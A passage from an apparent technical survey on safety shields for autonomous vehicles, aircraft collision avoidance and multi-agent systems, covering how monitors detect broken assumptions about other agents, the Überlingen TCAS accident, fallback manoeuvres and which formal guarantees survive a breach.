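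Lin and colleagues gain time by evaluating the formula on predicted states. A neural network predicts the next five states, and the monitor calculates their robustness, subtracts an allowance for prediction errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The allowance adapts to recent errors so that it is too small about 10% of the time. Their theorem makes no assumptions about the data, but it guarantees this rate only as a long-run average. With their settings, the average rate over T steps can exceed 10% by up to 21/T. One of their test cars drove for at most 200 steps at a time, which allows a rate of up to 20.5%. In the experiments, the monitor still caught a larger share of collisions than the alternatives in nearly all cases.

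### How long it takes to learn about a person

Predictions about people take longer to correct than predictions about speeds. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) treat the robot's estimate as the state of a system and the person's actions as inputs that change it. This lets them compute the shortest and longest time in which those actions could bring the estimate to a given level of confidence.

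One of their examples uses a confidence value like that of Fisac and colleagues. A robot in a bookshop assumes that a pedestrian is walking to the door and observes her every 0.45 s. It starts out 50% sure that this assumption is right. In the open space near the door, it needs at least 0.9 s to become 90% sure that the assumption is wrong. In a cramped corner it needs up to 2.72 s, because the shelves force people to take the same steps wherever they are going. These are best cases, in which she moves in the most revealing way. A robot that starts out more confident in its assumption takes longer.

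In another simulation, an automated car turns left while an oncoming driver either turns or goes straight. The car guards against both possibilities at first, then commits to one. The table shows the closest distance between the cars, averaged over all runs. A negative number means they overlapped.

| Car's initial belief | Commits after 0.33 s | Commits after the worst-case learning time |
|---|---|---|
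| Correct | 0.19 m | 0.58 m |
| Even odds | −0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Wrong | −1.55 m | 0.54 m |

A car that waited for the worst-case time was much safer on average, and it still got closer to its destination than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. But the distances varied by about 0.8 m (one standard deviation), so the averages don't show that every run was safe. The calculation also assumes that the driver takes only actions that are reasonably likely for their true goal, so a driver who wanted to mislead the car could take longer to reveal that goal.

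Trust in an assumption also returns slowly. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that starts 90% sure that a pedestrian is moving at random. If she walks almost straight, the robot needs between 3.2 s and 11.2 s to become 90% sure of this. This delay makes the robot slower but doesn't endanger her.

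Some wrong models never trigger an alarm. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot assumes that a person is heading for one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. Neither goal explains her path well, yet the robot can only shift its belief from one to the other. In simulation, a robot with a standard predictor collided with her. Their predictor treats every sufficiently likely action as possible, without relying on exact probabilities. Its predictions included the path between the goals, so the robot avoided her without having to detect the error.

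### Breaches that do no harm

A monitor can also raise an alarm over a broken assumption that does no harm. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart and then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike the training data, but the network often kept the pole upright anyway. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar data would have gone off needlessly in those cases.

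The follower's alarm also has to depend on the gap, because the follower only needs to brake normally when the vehicle 30 m ahead brakes hard.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggest working out in advance when each assumption matters. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that its detector never misses an obstacle and never reports one that isn't there. False reports and the accuracy of distance measurements matter only while the detector reports an obstacle, and missed obstacles matter only while it reports none. (The paper's formula swaps the two detection assumptions, contrary to this explanation.) The reasoning works for one obstacle at a time, since a detector that reports one obstacle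 may still miss another.

### Measuring confidence in assumptions

Many assumptions can't be checked directly. The underwater vehicle doesn't know its true distance from an obstacle, so it can't tell for certain whether its sonar is accurate. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, then combines the estimates according to the logic of the safety proof. If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply their probabilities, so 90% for each gives 81%. If both estimates are accurate, this figure is exact when the assumptions are independent, and the true probability is between 80% and 90% even when they aren't.

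The monitors must be calibrated, meaning that assumptions they rate 80% likely hold about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate them by adjusting their outputs using recorded data, and can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution. They prove that if the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, it overstates the probability of safety by at most the same amount, because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold.

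Inferring danger from a low confidence value is harder, since a system may stay safe after its assumptions fail. The inference works only if breaches usually lead to failures. Ruchkin and colleagues call assumptions with this property safety-relevant, and their bound on the monitor's average error grows with the share of harmless breaches.

The method was tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. A standard score for how well a monitor separates safe runs from unsafe ones is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Multiplying the two confidence values scored 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, while the better of the two separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.80. However, in the worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both cases. The theory allows even larger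 errors. If each monitor is wrong by at most 5 points, the product is only proved to be wrong by at most 30.

A vehicle can use these values to decide when to slow down or keep a larger distance, if doubt builds up over many seconds. They are less suitable for triggering emergency braking, where the follower has half a second to decide and either braking needlessly or failing to brake can cause a crash.

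## Does a safe fallback exist?

Detecting a broken assumption in time helps only if a safe response still exists. A car's usual fallback is to stop, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. It has to climb or descend, and whether that is safe depends on what the aircraft it is trying to avoid does at the same moment. The fallback therefore relies on its own assumptions about how that aircraft will behave.

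### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane carrying two pilots collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing everyone on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, the predecessor of ACAS X. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were flying level at 36,000 ft on crossing paths.

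| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS II alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts to instruct the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS II advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS II advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS II advises the Tupolev to climb faster, but both are still descending |
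| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit who had no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS II was calling for a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning. After his second instruction he turned to another aircraft, so he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were following a TCAS descent.

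Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's plan would also have worked, because the Tupolev descended about 1,100 ft before the collision and would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level. Russia had also published a right-of-way rule, under which a pilot who sees another aircraft on the left descends and one who sees it on the right climbs. Under that rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed. Each of these plans is safe if both crews follow it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II.

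The BFU found the rules for pilots incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manual also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory.

### Reversing an advisory

TCAS II could already reverse an advisory in 2002, when both aircraft carried version 7. A reversal changes the directions for both aircraft, so the Boeing would have climbed and the Tupolev would have had permission to do what it was already doing. According to the BFU, version 7 required four conditions:

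- The predicted separation has to be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 ft.
- The aircraft must already be more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.
- At least 9 s must have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 s must remain before the predicted collision.

The time conditions would have allowed a reversal at Überlingen for about 23 s, so the height conditions must have prevented it. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates, and 8 s before the collision their heights still differed by less than 100 ft. Meanwhile, the advisory to descend faster brought the Boeing closer to the Tupolev's height.

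The conditions are strict because frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust in the system. A single sign of disobedience is also weak evidence. For example, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls six seconds after the advisory to climb, then pushed them forward three seconds later. A system that reacted at once to each movement might have reversed its advice twice.

Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the changed logic issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. Version 7.1 later revised the reversal logic, correcting one of the two potential safety problems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says the new version fixes. The revision addresses what the US aviation authority, the FAA, calls a vertical chase, in which two aircraft climb or descend together without separating.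 The Flight Safety Foundation explains that this can happen when either aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory, or when an aircraft without TCAS II moves in a way that counteracts the other's avoidance manoeuvre.

A reversal needs time to work. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min and TCAS II reverses the advisory to a climb at the same rate. The pilot takes 2.5 s to react and then accelerates at 0.35 g, the values TCAS II assumes when it tells a crew to descend faster. After 10 s, the aircraft is about 260 ft higher than if it had kept descending. After 4 s, the shortest time version 7 allowed, the difference is only about 13 ft.

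### What counts as following an advisory

TCAS II assumes that pilots respond to a first advisory within 5 s and accelerate vertically at about 0.25 g. The Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what TCAS II advised. The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot after about two seconds and began to descend, and the BFU judged that they had reacted correctly. But the flight recorder shows a change in vertical acceleration of only about 0.1 g. The aircraft took at least 12 s to reach the advised 1,500 ft/min, whereas the assumed response would take about 8 s.

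The compliance rate therefore depends on how compliance is defined. At Überlingen, one of the two crews complied if only the direction of the manoeuvre counts, but neither did if the acceleration must also reach a quarter of gravity. The games of Cleaveland and colleagues also assume at least this acceleration, so their proofs would not cover the Boeing's response. A single accident can't show how often pilots disobey advisories or respond too gently. That would take recordings of many advisories on ordinary flights.

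Crews get little practice in following such advisories. The Tupolev's pilots had passed their TCAS training without a simulator, and their airline reported that they had never experienced a real TCAS event. TCAS version 7.1 replaces the phrase "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", which the FAA describes as a clearer way to tell pilots to reduce their vertical speed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA expected older versions to stay in service, so an aircraft with the new logic may still meet one without it.

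### Keeping an emergency stop ready

A road vehicle can prepare its fallback before anything goes wrong. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a planner that keeps a fail-safe trajectory, a complete emergency manoeuvre that it has already checked. In each planning cycle, the software goes through these steps:

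1. It proposes a path that follows the intended route for one cycle and then switches to an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
2. It calculates everywhere that other vehicles could be during that time.
3. If the path avoids all those places, the car drives the intended part and stores the emergency part.
4. If no proposed path passes the check, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

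The safety argument is by induction. The car starts with a checked emergency manoeuvre. In every later cycle, it either finds a new one or carries out the one it has, so it is always on a path that has passed the check. The argument relies on the planner running on schedule and other vehicles staying within the limits used in step 2.

The limits resemble those in Koschi and Althoff's set-based prediction. In one illustration, other vehicles can accelerate, brake or turn at up to 10 m/s², and the software can allow for ordinary speeding, such as driving 10% over the limit. It also places imaginary vehicles at the edges of the car's field of view, wherever a hidden vehicle with right of way could emerge. Each can be anywhere along the edge, with any direction and speed within stated ranges.

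Suppose the car can see 50 m along a crossing road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A hidden vehicle travelling at 55 km/h would take about 3.3 s to reach the junction, so the car may cross if it can clear the junction in 3 s. At 80 km/h, the hidden vehicle would arrive after about 2.3 s, while the car is still in the junction.

Like the fallbacks in ModelPlex, the stored manoeuvre is safe only if the other agents stay within the same limits. It protects the car when the planner fails or another driver makes an unexpected but permitted move. If another agent breaks those limits, the manoeuvre protects the car only if the designers checked it against wider ones.

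*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) uses the stored manoeuvre to make a car less cautious. The planner finds an efficient path that accepts a small probability of collision, then checks whether a fail-safe trajectory would still exist after the first step. If so, the car takes that step; otherwise it uses the backup. The backup must allow for any legal motion of the surrounding vehicles and end in a state from which the car can stay safe. The car can therefore plan its next few seconds around what other drivers will probably do, while committing to only one step at a time. The highway simulations covered ordinary traffic and an emergency, and the backup kept the car safe in the emergency.

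### When standing still is not safe

Many emergency manoeuvres end with the vehicle at rest. Whether this is safe depends on who else is on the road.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s has another car 15 m behind it at the same speed, and the rear driver takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the rear car hits it after 3 s at a closing speed of 6 m/s. At 9 m/s², the collision comes after 2 s at 12 m/s. The rear driver stops in time only if the front car brakes at about 5.2 m/s² or less. If a third vehicle ahead forces the front car to brake harder than that, braking can't prevent both collisions. Orzechowski and colleagues leave out hidden vehicles behind the car in its own lane, reasoning that the rear driver would be to blame.

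At a junction, the same stop may leave the car in the path of crossing traffic. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to stop. If it starts braking 5 m before the crossing lane, it comes to rest 3.3 m inside it. Once the car can no longer stop before the lane, its emergency plan has to be to drive through the junction.

A railway crossing is worse because the train can hardly react. A train at 30 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 450 m and 30 s to stop. A car that stops on the tracks behind a queue is safe only if no train is closer than 450 m and the train driver notices the car immediately. Stopping is a safe fallback only where the car can remain safely, so the car needs to see a free space on the far side before it enters the crossing.

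Software designers sometimes exempt the final stop from this check. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) arrange a robot's possible behaviours in layers. If the preferred behaviour fails a safety check, the robot tries a more conservative one or briefly continues its last command. If everything else fails, it uses a last resort such as stopping, which doesn't have to pass the check. The layers considerably reduced the risk of accidents in simulated driving, but they were designed mainly for software faults. When the leader brakes too hard, the follower loses 10 m by repeating its last command for half a second. Spieker and colleagues illustrate the last resort with the game Pac-Man, where the player stays put because of a bug in the route planner. That is safe while the ghosts are far away, but not once a ghost heads for the player.

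### Two plans with the same first step

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that makes the machine behave so that a safe fallback always exists, rather than assuming that one does. The method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from new measurements.

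The machines use a neural network to interpret camera images, and the fallback guards against wrong estimates from this network, for example in heavy rain. The fallback therefore can't use the camera. It has to bring the machine into a recovery set, a set of safe states in which a simple controller can keep it indefinitely using only its remaining sensors. For a delivery drone, this could be all the states in which it has landed in a field.

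At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and an emergency plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Both plans must begin with the same action, so that if an alarm comes one step later, the drone can follow the rest of the emergency plan from where it is. If the normal plan sent the drone forward while the emergency plan turned it back, the drone would already have moved forward when the alarm came, and the emergency plan would no longer match its position.

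The emergency plan remains available as long as the network's error stays within a stated limit at every step before the alarm, so the monitor must raise the alarm by the first step where the error exceeds that limit. The recoverability theorem for model violations in ModelPlex similarly requires the fallback to start when the violation begins. A camera monitor can meet this requirement because the controller can check each image before acting on it.

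No monitor for a neural network is perfect, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate theirs with recorded faults. The monitor gives each image an anomaly score, which is higher when the image is less familiar. From a set of test runs, the designers collect the scores at the first step where the network's error exceeded the limit. They then set the alarm threshold so low that, for a tolerance δ, only about a share δ of these recorded faults would have gone unnoticed. The probability that the whole run stays safe is at least

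1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − s

where N is the number of recorded faults and s measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. With δ = 0.08, 49 recorded faults and no such difference, the guarantee is 90%. The number of faults limits how strong the guarantee can be. A total risk of 10% requires at least 10 recorded faults, and a risk of one in a million requires a million.

### What the simulations found

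In the first simulation, a drone tries to land using its camera, which fails after 1.5 s. With an ordinary robust controller, which assumes that the camera's errors always stay within the limit, the drone crashes. With the new controller, it aborts the landing and flies up into open space.

In the second, the drone has to cross a busy road on which it must not land, so the recovery set has two parts, one on each side of the road. The drone stays able to land on the near side, slows down, and crosses only when it has found an emergency plan that ends on the far side. Another controller looks for an emergency plan only after the camera fails, when the drone is already above the road and has to land there.

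Both drone simulations use a perfect monitor. A third test uses the calibrated monitor on a simulated aircraft, which must stay within 6 m of the centre line as it taxis along a runway. The aircraft's network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback is to brake to a stop. The designers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed below the proven limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for risk tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would otherwise have failed, and the remaining stops were unnecessary. After a fault, the aircraft can't switch back to normal control, which would be a serious drawback for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

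### From faulty cameras to other drivers

The identical first step and the recovery set also apply directly when other agents break the shield's assumptions. A car can check before each step that an emergency plan would still work afterwards, and it can wait to enter a junction or railway crossing until it has an emergency plan that ends on the far side.

The condition on the monitor fits this setting less well. A monitor can reject a bad image before it affects any motion, but by the time it detects that the leader is braking too hard, the leader has already slowed and the gap is shrinking. The emergency plan has to allow for this movement in advance.

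It also must not depend on the assumption that has failed. The drone's emergency plan doesn't use the camera, although it does assume that the other sensors stay accurate. The follower's emergency plan should similarly work even if the leader brakes at more than 6 m/s². If the plan allows for 10 m/s² but the follower still brakes at 6 m/s², the required gap is 23.3 m, exactly as if the designers had assumed 10 m/s² from the start. The method only allows a shorter gap if the follower has something in reserve. If its brakes can reach 9 m/s² in an emergency, the required gap falls to

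10 + 400/18 − 400/20 = 12.2 m

The monitor then only has to decide, within the half second before the follower brakes, whether this leader calls for normal or emergency braking.

Calibration is the weakest part of the comparison. Weather doesn't adapt to the monitor, so recorded rain is a reasonable guide to future rain. But a hostile driver can look for ways to break the shield's assumptions that resemble ordinary driving, and then nothing limits how far s can rise.

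### What each response assumes

Every response to a breach relies on something that other agents will still do.

| Response | Assumption about others | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | The leader's braking has some limit, and traffic behind can stop too | A car follows closely |
| Evasion | The space beside the vehicle stays free | Another vehicle moves into it |
| Reversal | The disobedient aircraft keeps going the same way | Its crew changes course, or too little time remains |
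| Strategy from a wider game | Others stay within the wider limits | The machine is already outside the wider game's winning region |
| Handover to a human | The danger develops slowly enough for a person to understand it | The person has too little time or conflicting information |

Steering around the leader can avoid a collision when braking can't. In the two-car example, with a gap of 10 m and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², the alarm goes off after half a second. If the follower then holds its speed and steers sideways at 4 m/s², it will have moved about 2.3 m to the side by the time it reaches the leader's rear bumper, slightly more than the width of a typical car. By then it is moving sideways at over 4 m/s and needs roughly another 2.3 m to straighten out, so the maneuver relies on every driver in the next lane staying out of that space.

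Falling back to a wider game helps the follower only slightly, as did revising the leader's assumed braking limit. If the shield switches from the 6 m/s² game to the 10 m/s² game after the leader has braked at 8 m/s² for half a second, the follower must have started at least 21.5 m behind. That is less than 2 m closer than if the shield had used the wider game throughout.

Handing over to a person takes the most time. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work that assumes such a handover is safe. In the two-car example, about 1.6 s pass between the alarm and the crash, so a passenger who needs 2 s to look up and find the brake is too late. A person may still be the best fallback for a slow problem, such as a ship drifting off course. The person may also have to deal with conflicting instructions. At Überlingen, TCAS II relied on the pilots to carry out its advisories, and the Tupolev's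 crew had only a few seconds to choose between two contradictory instructions.

### When one emergency causes another

An emergency manoeuvre may itself break another agent's assumptions. Suppose three cars drive at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, and each assumes that the one ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s². The first car brakes at 8 m/s². The second can also brake at 8 m/s², does so after half a second and just avoids a collision. The third car now faces the same breach, but it can brake at only 6 m/s², so it hits the second at about 7 m/s.

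If the third car and every car behind it can also brake at 8 m/s², no car collides. But cars that brake harder than they need to can still cause trouble for the cars behind. Suppose each car brakes 0.5 m/s² harder than the one ahead, for extra margin. The second brakes at 8.5 m/s², the third at 9 m/s² and the fifth at 10 m/s², which is about the physical limit, so the sixth can't brake harder still. A car's fallback should therefore brake only as hard as the car's own gap requires.

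Designers can avoid such chains by allowing only emergency manoeuvres that fall within every other agent's adversary model. RSS does this by not requiring evasive braking beyond the agreed limit, but this allows some crashes that harder braking would have prevented. Orzechowski and colleagues' planner avoids those crashes if every car assumes a braking limit of 10 m/s², because an ordinary emergency stop then breaks no assumption. However, the cars have to keep longer gaps.

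Agents can also coordinate their emergency maneuvers by radio. TCAS II computers coordinate the directions of their advisories, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. They don't coordinate the later advisories to climb or descend faster, which is why the Boeing was told to descend faster 14 s before the Tupolev was told to climb faster. Radio coordination also replaces the assumption about how other agents move with an assumption that they follow their advisories, since it works only if both crews do.

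## Which guarantees survive and which are lost

Some breaches of a shield's assumptions end without a crash, as when a lead vehicle eases off the brake or an intruding aircraft levels out. The designers then need to know which of their proofs apply to the rest of the trip.

### Testing the present state

A guarantee of the form J → [α]Q covers every state that satisfies the invariant J, however the machine reached that state. If a follower 12 m behind a slower leader satisfies J, the guarantee applies whether the leader has just broken a limit or has driven gently all day.

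In normal operation, each passed monitor check extends the safety proof from one measurement to the next. A breach interrupts the proof, but the shield can restart it by checking that J holds for the latest measurements, because Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about replacing a bad command needs no other information about the past.

After a breach, the shield can therefore make these checks in order:

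1. If the state satisfies the invariant, the original guarantee applies again in full.
2. If it doesn't, but the state lies in the winning region of a game with wider bounds that the designers solved in advance, the guarantee of that game applies.
3. Otherwise, the designers have proved nothing about what happens next.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.5 s, then at 6 m/s² or less. The follower holds its speed for that half second and starts braking as the breach ends. By then the leader has slowed to 16 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 1 m. The invariant requires a gap of

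v_f²/2b − v_l²/2B = 400/12 − 256/12 = 12 m

A follower that began 13 m behind is now exactly 12 m behind, so the original proof just covers it. One that began 12 m behind is now 11 m behind. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² to a stop, which the original model allows, that follower hits the leader at about 3.5 m/s.

For the second check, suppose the designers have also solved a game in which the leader may brake at up to 10 m/s² and the follower may use emergency braking of 9 m/s². From the same speeds, the follower needs a gap of 400/18 − 256/20 ≈ 9.4 m.

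| Gap before the breach | Gap after it | Guarantee that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 22 m | The original one, and the learner may hold its speed |
| 13 m | 12 m | The original one, but the follower must brake at once |
| 12 m | 11 m | That of the wider game, with braking at 9 m/s² |
| 10 m | 9 m | None |

The wider game helps the follower with the 11 m gap only because it also allows the follower to brake harder. Widening the leader's limit alone shrinks the winning region, so a state that fails the original test would fail this one too. (The exception is an invariant that is stricter than it needs to be, so that it excludes states from which the machine could still win.)

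In the last row, the follower could still avoid a crash. With 9 m/s² of braking, it would stop in time behind any leader that brakes at no more than about 9.7 m/s². The designers could have proved this in advance, but the shield can only use the games they solved.

Sensor errors make the test stricter. If the leader's measured speed can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the follower must have begun 13.3 m behind. The restored guarantee also depends on the same 6 m/s² limit as before, which this leader has already exceeded once.

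### What happens to each kind of guarantee

Designers prove other guarantees besides safety from now on. In the table, a brief breach is one that ends and after which all agents keep to the model, while a lasting breach is one in which the agent goes on breaking its limit.

| Guarantee | After a brief breach | During a lasting breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety up to the breach | Survives | Survives |
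| Correctness of the machine's own actions | Survives | Survives while the shield has an action to permit |
| Safety from now on | Returns if the state passes the test | Lost, unless a wider game covers the breach |
| Safety for a limited time | Returns, often for a shorter time | Holds only for the time the other agent needs to cause a collision |
| Safety towards agents that comply | Survives if it has its own proof and the response respects their assumptions | Survives on the same conditions, until a collision |
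| Probability of safety | Holds on average if breaches are as rare as the model assumes, but not for this trip | Lost |
| Liveness | Survives if the state passes the test and the fallback isn't final | Lost if the task needs the broken assumption |
| Absence of fault | Survives if the machine did its own duty | Survives on the same condition |

The shield's safety guarantee still holds for the time before another agent breaks an assumption, but the shield may not be able to determine exactly when the breach happened. If the follower takes measurements at 0 s, 0.5 s and 1 s and the leader starts to brake too hard at 0.8 s, the proof covers the follower until 0.8 s, but the monitor can confirm this only up to 0.5 s. The guarantee is mostly useful for investigating accidents afterwards.

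The guarantee that the machine's own actions are correct survives because the controller monitor's check doesn't depend on the leader's braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* turns verified rules that allow several actions into controllers that always pick one, and these controllers inherit the rules' safety properties. A breach by the leader doesn't change this, but the inherited properties assume a compliant leader, so a follower can choose every command correctly and still crash. Some shields also define permitted actions only inside the winning region, so there is no permitted action to compare a command with outside it. The two-car shield avoids this problem because it always permits braking.

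A guarantee of safety for a limited time can hold even when the invariant doesn't. The follower with the 11 m gap is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader is travelling at 16 m/s. If the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the cars can't touch for about 2.7 s. This falls to about 1.5 s if the leader may brake at up to 10 m/s², and to 0.6 s if it may stop instantly. The 0.6 s guarantee doesn't depend on how hard the leader brakes, so it survives any breach of the braking assumption. That is too short for a passenger to take over, but a controller could begin steering into a clear adjacent lane. Once the time runs out, the follower needs a new proof, as the aircraft do in the bounded-time models of ACAS X.

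Whether safety towards the other agents survives depends on how the designers wrote the theorem. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are the assumptions about the leader and about a car in the next lane, and P₁ and P₂ mean that the follower hits neither. A single joint theorem has the form

(Q₁ ∧ Q₂) → (P₁ ∧ P₂)

and a breach by the leader makes all of it vacuous, including the part about the car in the next lane. Two separate theorems have the form

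(Q₁ → P₁) ∧ (Q₂ → P₂)

and the second one still holds when the leader breaks Q₁. The follower keeps this protection as long as it stays in its lane, and gives it up if it swerves around the leader.

A collision can end the protection of a car further back even if the follower does nothing wrong. Suppose the follower is 10 m behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop, and a third car with the same delay and brakes is 10 m behind the follower. The follower brakes at 6 m/s², as the third car assumes, but hits the leader after 2.1 s. If the impact stops the follower instantly, that assumption no longer holds, and the third car hits the follower at about 10 m/s, which is faster than the first impact.

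Probabilities need more care, because they describe many trips rather than one. For any shield,

P(crash) ≤ P(breach) + P(crash without a breach)

Suppose a proof limits crashes to one in a million trips when no assumption is breached, and the lead car brakes harder than assumed on one trip in 1,000. The designers can then promise at most about one crash in 1,000 trips, because the proof doesn't cover trips with a breach. If they also know that only one breach in 100 leads to a crash, the bound falls to about 11 in a million. But on a trip where the lead car has just braked too hard, the chance of a crash is one in 100. If drivers' habits change permanently and breaches occur on one trip in ten, the old figures no longer apply.

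*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about language-model agents, proposes writing this kind of tolerance into the guarantee itself. Assumptions could fail by up to a stated amount, and the guarantee would weaken at most in proportion. The aim is similar to that of input-to-state safety, but the paper only proposes this, and only for a single agent.

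Liveness guarantees, such as "the car eventually reaches its destination", often survive a brief breach because they allow delays. If the leader stops for a minute without a crash and then drives on, the follower can still arrive, but it never will if the leader parks in the only lane. With a deadline, even a short delay can break the guarantee. A 12 km trip at 20 m/s takes 10 minutes, so a car with an 11-minute deadline can stop for at most a minute in total. The remaining time is then part of the state, and the same test applies to it. The fallback itself can also end a liveness guarantee. In Sinha and colleagues' simulation, the aircraft can't return to normal control after an emergency stop, even if the alarm was false.

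The guarantee that the machine is not at fault survives both kinds of breach, because under rules such as RSS its fault depends on its own response. Unlike the invariant, fault also depends on history. Under RSS, a 5 m gap is the front car's fault if that car has just cut in, but the rear car's fault if it crept up, so the designers need a record of what happened. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors can supply part of this record, because they distinguish errors in the machine's own sensors and brakes from unsafe behaviour by its surroundings.

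### Shields that rely on other shields

The cases so far involve other agents without shields. When every machine has a shield, each shield can assume that the others work, and a breach of that assumption means that one of the machines is no longer following its own shield.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to make shields for large groups practical to compute. Their example is a line of cars whose front car is driven by something outside the system. Once a second, each of the other cars accelerates by 2 m/s², brakes by 2 m/s² or holds its speed. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m. Computing a single shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap cut to 50 m, the computation took 78 minutes, while computing a separate shield for each car took 3 seconds.

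Brorholt and colleagues' first attempt at separate shields failed. In their model, cars that collide stop and can no longer be controlled. A car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and once hit, it can't keep its distance from the car ahead. Only the rearmost car's shield could therefore guarantee the required gap. They solve this by letting each car assume that the car behind will never hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

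The promises are ordered to prevent circular reasoning. Car 1, at the back, relies on no other car, car 2 may rely on car 1, and car 3 may rely on cars 1 and 2. The main theorem shows that all gaps stay safe if every car keeps to its shield. The paper doesn't cover what happens if a car departs from its shield, but the proof gives part of the answer, because the argument for each car uses only the promises of cars earlier in the order.

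Suppose car 4 in a line of ten stops following its shield. Cars 1 to 3 keep their guarantees, as long as the other cars still move as the model allows, because their proofs don't depend on car 4's guarantee. Car 4 loses its guarantee, and so do cars 5 to 9, because their proofs assume that all earlier cars meet their guarantees. If car 4 hits car 5, car 5 stops. If car 6 is 30 m away and drives on at 20 m/s, the gap between cars 5 and 6 exceeds the 200 m limit after 8.5 s.

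Cars 7 to 9 may still be safe in practice. All the cars use copies of one shield, whose only inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The only assumption it needs about other cars is that the car behind won't hit it, so a failure would have to spread from car to car to reach car 9. Designers who tracked which assumptions each shield actually uses could notify a car exactly when its guarantee has lapsed.

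Recomputing the shields after the breach takes only seconds, but it wouldn't restore car 5's original property, because no shield can enforce that property without the guarantee from the car behind. The designers would have to settle for a weaker property, for example that car 5 never hits car 6 unless something hits car 5 first.

In a second example from the paper, ten production units in a chemical plant pass liquid to each other. Each has a 50-litre tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and each pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. Unit 9 supplies a consumer through two pipes but has only one outside source, so its guarantee against running dry depends on the units that feed it. If they all run dry, unit 9 can lose up to 6.3 − 2.15 = 4.15 litres per second, so a full tank lasts at least 12 s. The guarantee against overflow survives because unit 9 can always close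 its own inlets, so a separate overflow shield would keep working even after every other unit had failed.

### Promises that support each other

Ordering the promises rules out some useful kinds of cooperation. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) let every agent rely on all the others. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract.

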